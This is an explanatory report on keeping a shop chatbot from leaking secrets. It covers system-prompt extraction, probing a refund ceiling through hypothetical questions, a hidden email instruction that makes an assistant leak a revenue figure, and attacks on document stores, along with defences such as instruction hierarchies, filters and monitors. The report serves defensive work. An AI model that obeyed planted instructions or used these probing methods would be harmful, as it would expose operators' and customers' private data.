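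The shop can't remove everything, because the assistant needs to see orders to help with deliveries. For information the assistant has to fetch, the shop needs ordinary software to check who is asking. OWASP's 2025 entry on system prompts says that such checks must be deterministic, so that the same request from the same person always gets the same decision, and that LLMs are not currently suited to this.

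*ARBITER* (2025) describes an AI-driven filter for role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as manager or driver instead of to individuals. The filter got about 15% of decisions wrong on synthetic data. A database that compares a customer number with the number on an order doesn't make errors of this kind, though if the rule is written wrongly, it will apply that rule every time.

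### The password and the host name

The shop's developers can start by removing the items the model never needed. The application runs lookup_order for the model, so it can keep the database password and host name in its own settings.

The shop also deletes the developer's note that put the host name in the prompt. If the database doesn't respond, lookup_order now returns a neutral message with a reference number, and the full error goes to a log that only staff can read. OWASP recommends keeping configuration details out of error messages. An error about a mistyped order number should stay specific, because it helps the customer correct the mistake and reveals nothing about the server.

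Advice on the prompt is less consistent. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* tells operators to guard a system prompt like an API key and attributes this advice to OWASP, but OWASP's own entry says not to treat the prompt as a secret. The shop can avoid choosing between them by keeping anything that needs guarding out of the prompt.

### The refund ceiling

In the original design, the assistant applies the £200 limit itself, so a customer who persuades it that a manager has approved £900 may get a promise of £900. The shop removes the figure from the prompt and adds a second tool, request_refund, which takes an order number and a sum. The tool's code checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the sum is no more than the customer paid, and that all refunds on that order total no more than £200. Without the last check, someone could claim £600 as three refunds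 of £200. The code then either pays the refund or passes the claim to staff, and the application shows the decision to the customer directly, so the customer doesn't depend on the model to report it correctly.

A customer can still infer the ceiling, because a £190 claim goes through at once and a £210 claim doesn't. But the assistant no longer knows the figure, so it can't answer a hypothetical question about £190. The search that took seven questions now takes seven real claims, each tied to an order. The shop would lose this advantage if it let the assistant check in advance whether a sum would qualify. Customers who compared their experiences would probably still find the figure eventually.

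Disclosing a transaction limit matters much less once software outside the model enforces it, because the limit then works whether or not anyone knows it. OWASP's example of a bank's system prompt assumes that someone who learns of the $5,000 transaction limit can go on to exceed it. This is plausible if the model enforces the limit, since an attacker can tailor a message to get around it. But a customer who knows the limit still can't transfer $5,001 if the bank's payment software enforces it.

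Customers who know the ceiling can still exaggerate small claims, but keeping it secret was never good protection against that. Besides asking for photographs, the shop could have staff review repeated claims from the same customer.

### Other customers' orders

The lookup_order function needs the biggest change, because it logs in with an account that can read every order. In the new version, the application takes the customer's identity from their login and adds it to the call, and the database returns an order only if it belongs to that customer. This removes the confused deputy problem. The identity must not be a parameter that the model fills in, because a customer could then claim to be someone else and the model might pass the claim on. The function should also give the same reply for another customer's order as for an order that doesn't exist, so that customers can't find out which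 order numbers are real.

The new function also returns less data. A customer who wants to know when a table will arrive needs the delivery date but already knows their own name and address. If the function leaves out the name and address, a mistake elsewhere can't expose them. Returning less would also have limited the damage in Quarkslab's test, where a request for structured data made the assistant pass on more of its tools' output.

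SecureFlag recommends giving the model only the tools and parameters each task needs, and keeping hints about roles out of the tool descriptions. A parameter that adds staff notes to an order, for example, belongs in a separate tool for staff. OWASP goes further and recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access.

### The handbook and stored conversations

Customers have no reason to search the staff handbook, so the shop gives their assistant a separate set of help pages. A second assistant, for employees, still searches the handbook, but only managers may read some parts of it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends document stores that check permissions and strictly separate groups of users. The store has to apply the permissions before a passage enters the context, since the model may repeat anything it receives.

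This works only if each passage has the right permissions. If one chunk contains both the advice on transit damage and the sum the shop reclaims from its courier, the shop has to hide the whole chunk or split it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a finer method that removes personal details and trade secrets from a document before it reaches the model. But software has to recognise those details, and it can miss some.

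Conversations also need to be kept separate. The server ties each conversation's identifier to a login, and the application excludes notes about other customers before it searches the saved notes. Bodea and colleagues warn that a system may later reveal stored prompts and responses to other users, so stored replies need the same separation. If the shop saves answers to common questions to cut costs, it can reuse an answer about how to assemble a table but not one about when a particular customer's table will arrive.

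The redesign has these effects on what customers can learn:

| Item | Where it is now | Can a customer learn it from the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | The application's settings | Gone |
| The host name orders-db2 | The application's settings and the staff log | Gone |
| The £200 refund ceiling | The code behind request_refund | Still inferable from which claims succeed |
| The courier's payments to the shop | The staff handbook | Gone |
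| Other customers' orders | The order database, behind an ownership check | Gone, as long as the check works |
| Notes about other customers | Separate stores | Gone, as long as the stores stay separate |
| The tools' names and parameters | The tool schemas | Still visible |
| Tone instructions and returns policy | The system prompt | Still visible |

### When several people read the answer

Checking one person's permissions isn't enough if other people will read the result. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue that an assistant should use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on part of their approach.

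In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds a figure of $7 million in her files and proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing confidential in the draft and sends it. A filter for revenue figures would also miss the leak. If the assistant had also checked Bob's permissions, it would have asked Alice first or kept the revenue figure out of the context. The same rule should prevent leaks like those Beede found in shared Slack threads, although an assistant in a large group might then have very few documents to work with.

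The rule is stricter for fine-tuned models, because nobody can set permissions on individual facts in the weights. Bhatt and colleagues would give such a model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training set. Customers aren't allowed to read each other's support chats, so the furniture shop couldn't offer them a model fine-tuned on those chats.

A company that trains a model on its documents has to choose between including more documents and serving more users. Suppose three managers are allowed to read the support chats, two of them can also read the courier contract, and one of those two can also read the pay records. A model trained only on the chats can serve all three managers. Adding the contract reduces this to two, and adding the pay records reduces it to one.

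Bhatt and colleagues represent the problem as a graph that links each document to everyone who may read it. They look for a biclique, a group of documents and people in which every person may read every document. One way to choose is to take the biclique with the most links. Here that is the chats and the contract with two managers, which has 2 × 2 = 4 links, while the other two options have three each. Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, they collect the documents that everyone on it may read, then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. They keep the largest result.

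### Costs and limits

The redesigned assistant is a little less helpful because it can't tell customers in advance whether a claim will need a member of staff. It still needs some internal facts. Anthropic advises operators to describe tools in detail, which conflicts somewhat with SecureFlag's advice to reveal little. The shop can mostly satisfy both by explaining fully what each tool does and leaving out who has special access.

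*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that privacy and access controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or the quality of search results. Some of the controls it covers are elaborate, such as encrypting a document store while keeping it searchable. A simpler check, such as a shop comparing a customer number with an order, has very little effect on any of these.

A more serious problem is that the permissions on a company's documents may already be wrong. A salary file in a folder open to everyone may go unnoticed for years. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it when someone asks about pay, and the permission check will allow it. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. They accept that companies need to find and correct these mistakes, but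 they don't estimate how common they are. Permissions also change, so a search index that updates its copy of them every night might still show documents to someone who lost access that morning.

Bodea and colleagues found that papers on RAG covered exposure among a company's own staff much less than leaks of personal information to the system's users. They rated access control at 0.65 for relevance in the literature but only 0.17 for maturity, on scales from 0 to 1. The maturity score applies to proposals in RAG research, so it doesn't show that ordinary database permissions, which companies have used for decades, are unreliable.

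Even correct permissions don't stop people from combining facts they are allowed to see. If the assistant gives exact stock figures, a competitor might learn that the shop had 40 tables on Monday, received 10 on Wednesday and had 25 left on Friday, and work out that it sold 40 + 10 − 25 = 25 tables. *Permit* (2026) lists a model's ability to recombine or infer information among the ways that leaks get past fixed rules, and a model could do this sum for anyone who asked. Saying only that the table is in stock would answer most customers' questions without revealing the sales. According to SC Media's summary of the 2026 OWASP list, attackers may also infer information about other customers' documents in shared systems, even with authentication controls in place.

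### After a disclosure

Suppose the shop is still using the old design when a customer reports that the assistant gave them a stranger's address. The model may have invented the address, so the shop first has to check whether it is real and where it came from. The shop should be able to find this out from a log of what the application sent to the model at that turn.

If a password may have leaked, it is better to replace it before confirming the leak, because replacing it takes little work. The shop creates a new password, switches the application to it and cancels the old one. It then checks the database's records for earlier logins from unfamiliar machines. SC Media cites a figure from the security company Cobalt that companies take just under 30 days on average to fix a generative AI vulnerability, which would be far too long to leave a leaked password working.

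The shop should also switch off lookup_order until the function checks who owns an order, and have staff answer delivery questions in the meantime. Once the developers have fixed the function, a tester can send it the same request directly and check that it no longer returns the record.

The shop should next search its logs for earlier exposures by listing every call to lookup_order in which the logged-in customer didn't own the order. This is more accurate than searching the replies for addresses, which would mostly find customers' own. The database's log can't supply this list because under the old design it records every lookup as the assistant's, so the application needs to log both the customer and the order. OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. These logs may contain personal data, so few people should have access to them. The shop should also delete any copies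 of the stranger's address from saved notes and stored replies.

If personal data reached the wrong person, the shop may have a legal duty to report it. Under the UK's data protection law, an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. The log search may take longer than 72 hours, but the shop can report what it knows and add the rest later.

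If the model had memorised the address from its training data, correcting permissions would not remove it. The shop would have to filter the replies, switch models or rely on the developer to retrain the model.

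## How well do instructions, training, filters and monitoring work?

The redesign removed the refund ceiling and the host name from the context of the furniture shop's assistant. Many operators still leave such details in the context, because a redesign takes time or because the model can't apply a rule it isn't given. They have to rely on measures that make the model less likely to disclose these details, or that catch a disclosure before it reaches the user. Suppose the shop has not done the redesign, and its system prompt still contains the £200 ceiling and orders-db2.

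### Instructions to keep the prompt confidential

The simplest measure is a sentence in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving four frontier models known prompts, attacking them with JustAsk, and measuring how similar the extracted text was to the original. They tested each model with three versions of its prompt. The first had no protection, and the second had a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The third had about 2,500 characters describing JustAsk's types of attack, with a fixed refusal for the model to give when it detected one.

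| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | Instruction describing the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, and the longer one by 18.4%. Claude did slightly worse with the simple instruction than with none, though the difference of 0.016 could easily be noise.

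The percentages probably understate the effect, because a model that reveals nothing would still score above zero. The test prompts came from earlier extractions, so even a model's description of itself would partly match them. If such a description scored 0.5, the prompt itself would account for only 0.219 of the unprotected average of 0.719. The longer instruction removed 0.132 of that, or 60%. The 0.5 is a guess, because nobody measured the baseline. Without that measurement, scores above 0.5 for every model don't establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that attackers still got much of the prompt.

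The longer instruction had an advantage in the test because it listed the same types of attack that JustAsk uses, and a new type of attack wouldn't be on the list. Zheng and colleagues call 18.4% the practical upper bound for this kind of protection when the operator reaches the model through an API, but they tried only two wordings. *PSM* treats the wording as an optimisation problem and searches for text that reduces leakage while keeping the chatbot useful. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so an operator that rents its model could use it.

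Older studies disagree about whether instructions work. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* found them effective only against attacks the researchers had written by hand. Zhang and colleagues judged them inadequate after extracting supposedly secret prompts from Claude and Bing Chat. Both findings can be right, because an instruction may stop most attempts, but an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

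For the shop, the longer instruction would help against disguised requests for the configuration. It would not help when a customer asks whether the shop can refund £190, because that question isn't on any list of attacks and answering it is the assistant's job.

### Training models to rank instructions

A confidentiality instruction works only if the model gives it priority over the user's requests. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, from system messages down to tool output. This ranking originated in the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, and OpenAI later added a level for developers.

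Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a calculation on sets. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest role. At each step,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the shop's prompt forbids the assistant to name its server, orders-db2. If a customer demands the name, no reply can satisfy both the prompt and the customer, so the model should ignore the demand. But if the customer asks whether the shop can refund £190, a plain "yes" satisfies both, and the model should give it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise treats prompt extraction as a failure of the instruction hierarchy when the model's behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

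Training has helped a good deal against open requests for a secret, which conflict with the operator's instructions. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from a score. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or never using a certain word, so that a short program could check each reply. A second model, without safety training, wrote an attack for each task, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it.

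This kind of training can teach a model to refuse whenever it sees the word "password". To prevent that, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the model scored 0.613 instead of 0.773 for helpfulness on safety-related conversations.

Resistance to TensorTrust, a set of attacks from an online game, rose from 76% to 91% when the protected instruction was in the developer's message, which is where an operator's prompt goes. In another test, a tutor had to withhold the answer to a maths problem, and its success rate rose from 97% to 99%. Hints didn't count as failures, which is sensible for a tutor, but a patient student might get enough of them to work out the answer.

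The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. Successful attackers shared a bounty for each task. One version of the trained model had a monitor, a second copy of the model that was given the whole conversation and checked whether the latest reply broke the hierarchy.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
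|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

Training clearly helped, since the attackers tried harder and succeeded a third as often. The monitor's benefit is less certain. The last two rows represent about 31 and 19 successes, a difference that could be due to chance, and people made fewer attempts against the monitored version. The tasks also included rules about banned words and output formats, so these success rates cover more than stealing secrets.

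The rates are for one person working on one task, but most tasks had 17 attackers, and a single success is enough to expose a password. If every attempt had the same 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 17 attackers would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure would differ because real tasks vary in difficulty.

Training made the model's replies slightly worse in ordinary use. Judges preferred them to an older OpenAI model's replies 66% of the time, down from 71% before training. An operator that rents its model can't do this training, but it can compare models before choosing one.

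### Checking messages and replies

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's messages or the model's replies, so it doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

*Proxy Barrier* describes a filter that first sends each incoming message to a second model, which is told only to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the message probably contains an instruction strong enough to override a model's task, so the filter blocks it. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness against prompt leakage and jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety rules). However, the second model could easily repeat a question about a £190 refund, so the filter would let the question through. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough resources could also get past classifiers that look for suspicious messages.

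Filters on replies can search for particular strings, look for a canary planted in the prompt, or compare the reply's meaning with the prompt's. They would probably treat the following replies from the shop's assistant as follows:

| Reply | String search | Canary | Comparison of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt word for word | Catches it | Catches it if the model recites the canary too | Catches it |
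| The refund rule in other words | Misses it | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| The prompt in Finnish | Catches only names and figures that stay the same | Catches it if the canary survives translation | Depends on how well the filter handles Finnish |
| "Yes, I can refund that" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that checked the chatbot's replies for five-word sequences from the prompt, and found it insufficient. A translated copy of the prompt contains few such sequences, and the attacker can translate it back.

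A filter that compares the meaning of an answer with the prompt is harder to evade but harder to tune. The assistant's prompt contains the returns policy, so a good answer about returns should resemble it. A strict setting blocks useful answers, while a lenient one lets paraphrased secrets through. Comparing answers with a list of secret facts can work better than using the whole prompt, but the filter would still miss a "yes" that confirms a secret, because the word doesn't resemble any fact on the list.

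### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, avoid comparing texts and test whether a reply statistically depends on the hidden prompt. For each reply they calculate the mean log-likelihood, which is the average of

log P(next token | prompt, message, earlier tokens)

over the tokens in the reply. The result is high when the prompt makes the reply easy to predict, as it does when the model recites its instructions. Beforehand, the operator generates many replies with the prompt and many without it, and records how this score is distributed in each group. The filter then calculates how much more typical a new reply's score is of the first group than of the second. If the ratio is high enough, the filter treats the reply as a leak.

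When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and generates another with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. The user gets an ordinary-looking answer whether or not there was a leak. Refusing to answer would reveal correct guesses, since an attacker could have the chatbot repeat made-up prompts and see which ones the filter blocked.

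The researchers tested this on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The filter needs the probability of every token in the reply, which commercial services often don't provide to operators.

A more basic difficulty is that the shop wants its assistant's answers to depend on the prompt. If the filter flags an answer about a £190 refund, the replacement comes from a model that wasn't given the refund policy, so it may promise something the shop doesn't offer. If the filter lets the answer through, the customer learns something about the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model.

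### Replacing the prompt with a substitute

An operator can also replace the readable prompt with something that has the same effect on the model but makes no sense to a person. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) tested an early version of this. With an ordinary prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate, 105 attacks produced an average of 15.5 exact copies and 27.25 approximate ones. With obfuscated prompts, attacks recovered almost nothing. In one case the scoring program reported a leak only because the reply contained the word "poetic", which was not from the hidden instructions.

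ProxyPrompt (2025), by Zhuang and colleagues, replaces the prompt's words with embeddings. An optimisation program adjusts the embeddings' numbers over 50 passes through a set of typical questions, so that the model answers as it would with the real prompt. The numbers needn't correspond to any words, so an attacker who gets the model to recite its instructions should get nothing useful. Zhuang and colleagues report that this protected 94.7% of 264 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence.

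Zheng and colleagues say they couldn't include ProxyPrompt in their experiment because it needs access to the model's weights and a way to insert numbers in place of text, whereas commercial services accept prompts only as text. A shop that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could use ProxyPrompt, but one that rents a model would have to wait for the developer to offer it.

A substitute also has to preserve the behaviour that reveals the refund ceiling. Even if the substitute works perfectly, the assistant will still approve a £200 refund and pass a £210 request to a colleague. The substitute could hide the host name, but the shop can delete that instead.

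### Defences for document stores

Qi and colleagues tested four defences against their six attacks on document stores. Query blocking uses a language model to reject messages that seem intended to extract documents. A similarity threshold discards passages that don't match the question closely enough. System blocking adds an instruction not to reveal raw or private text, and summarising adds one to give only a short summary that answers the question.

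The threshold gave the strongest protection overall. The table shows the average share of different target passages among all the passages each attack fetched:

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RandomText | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandomToken | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| RandomEmb | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |

DGEA and RandomEmb lost the most because their queries are strings of tokens that don't closely match any passage. IKEA and CopyBreak use queries about the store's subject, which match about as well as a customer's would. A similarity threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but the search then missed many of the passages that ordinary users needed.

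Summarising didn't stop the search from fetching passages, but it greatly reduced copying. On the store of Vietnamese medical questions, the word-for-word overlap between DGEA's replies and the passages fell from 99% to 13%. But a summary of the handbook can still reveal that the courier refunds £40 per broken table.

System blocking, like query blocking, did little against IKEA's ordinary-looking questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection, and they leave how to coordinate several defences to future work.

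They also tested SAGE, which has a language model rewrite every document in advance so that the chatbot searches only the rewritten versions. It reduced the similarity between replies and source text more than summarising or system blocking did. Rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would have cost about $6,100 and taken more than ten days, whereas the 1,300 Pokémon entries cost $1.60 and took about two hours. A furniture shop's handbook is closer in size to the Pokémon collection, so the cost wouldn't be a problem. But SAGE is designed to preserve the documents' meaning, so the rewritten handbook might well still include the courier's £40.

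### Scoring a whole conversation

The refund questions get past all these measures because each one is harmless by itself. A monitor that scores the whole conversation can take into account that there are seven.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves someone probing for the ceiling, and a prober is five times as likely as an ordinary customer to ask about a specific sum. After one such question, the probability that the customer is probing is about 0.05%, and a monitor that scores each message separately would never estimate more than that. If each question counts as independent evidence, seven of them multiply the original odds by 5⁷, or 78,125, and raise the probability to about 89%.

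The questions aren't independent, because a genuine customer who asks about one sum is more likely to ask about another. For example, someone whose table arrived with several faults might well haggle. The evidence therefore builds up more slowly than in this calculation, and the prober can slow it further by asking about delivery dates in between.

Zheng and colleagues recommend tracking sequences of requests, but they didn't build or test a system to do it. The monitor that Guo and colleagues tested read the whole conversation, but only to check whether the latest reply broke the hierarchy. An honest answer about £190 doesn't break it, so the monitor would probably pass all seven answers.

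In August 2026, Meiri announced Akamai's planned detector, which is meant to recognise attempts to discover an assistant's tools, permissions, documents and internal rules. The announcement doesn't include detection or false alarm rates, so operators can't tell from it how well the detector works.

### False alarms

The false alarm rate matters so much because probers are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a prober, and a detector catches 90% of probers but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it will on average catch 0.9 probers and wrongly flag about 100 ordinary conversations, which is about 111 false alarms for each prober caught.

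The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on how common probing is. If one conversation in 100 involved a prober, the same detector would raise 1.1 false alarms for each true one. If one in 10,000 did, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.009% of ordinary conversations to keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones.

How the shop responds to an alarm therefore matters. If it blocks everyone the detector flags, it will turn away about 100 honest customers to stop one prober. Having staff read the flagged conversations, at three minutes each, would take about five hours for every 10,000 conversations the chatbot handles. This might be worthwhile for a bank protecting account records, but probably not for a shop protecting its refund ceiling. A milder response is to pass further refund questions in a flagged conversation to a member of staff, which delays honest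 customers a little and stops a prober from getting the next answer.

A second check on the flagged conversations can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, the two checks together would catch 81% of probers, with about 1.2 false alarms for each prober caught. In practice, a haggling customer wrongly flagged by one detector is likely to be flagged by the other too, so more false alarms would remain.

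### Limits on turns, history and accounts

The shop could limit each chat to, for example, five messages. A customer with two broken chairs and a late delivery would run out of messages before explaining the problem, and would have to start again. A prober loses much less, because the ceiling is the same in the next chat, so after five answers the prober writes down the remaining range, opens a new chat and continues.

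Clearing the history has similar drawbacks. In the CRELT experiments it reduced disclosure of memorised contact details by more than 70%, but those models were continuing old emails. Someone searching for the refund ceiling can keep their own notes. The honest customer has to repeat the order number and explain again that the leg is cracked. If the application deletes the old turns, a monitor can't use them either. The shop can keep them available to the monitor by logging the full conversation and sending the model only a shortened history.

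A prober can easily defeat per-conversation limits and monitors by using several accounts. If the prober asks each of the seven questions from a different account, every conversation contains one ordinary question about a refund. If each account were limited to two such questions a month, the prober would need four accounts. Customers comparing answers on a forum could piece together the same information without meaning any harm.

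The shop can try to link accounts that share a payment card, an address or an internet connection. This catches careless probers, but it also links families, students in one building and colleagues in an office. Counting questions about refund limits across all customers might reveal an unusual cluster of sums around £200, but not who was behind it. Making extra accounts expensive works better than trying to detect them. If the assistant discusses refunds only for a delivered order, someone who wants to use seven new accounts has to buy seven pieces of furniture.
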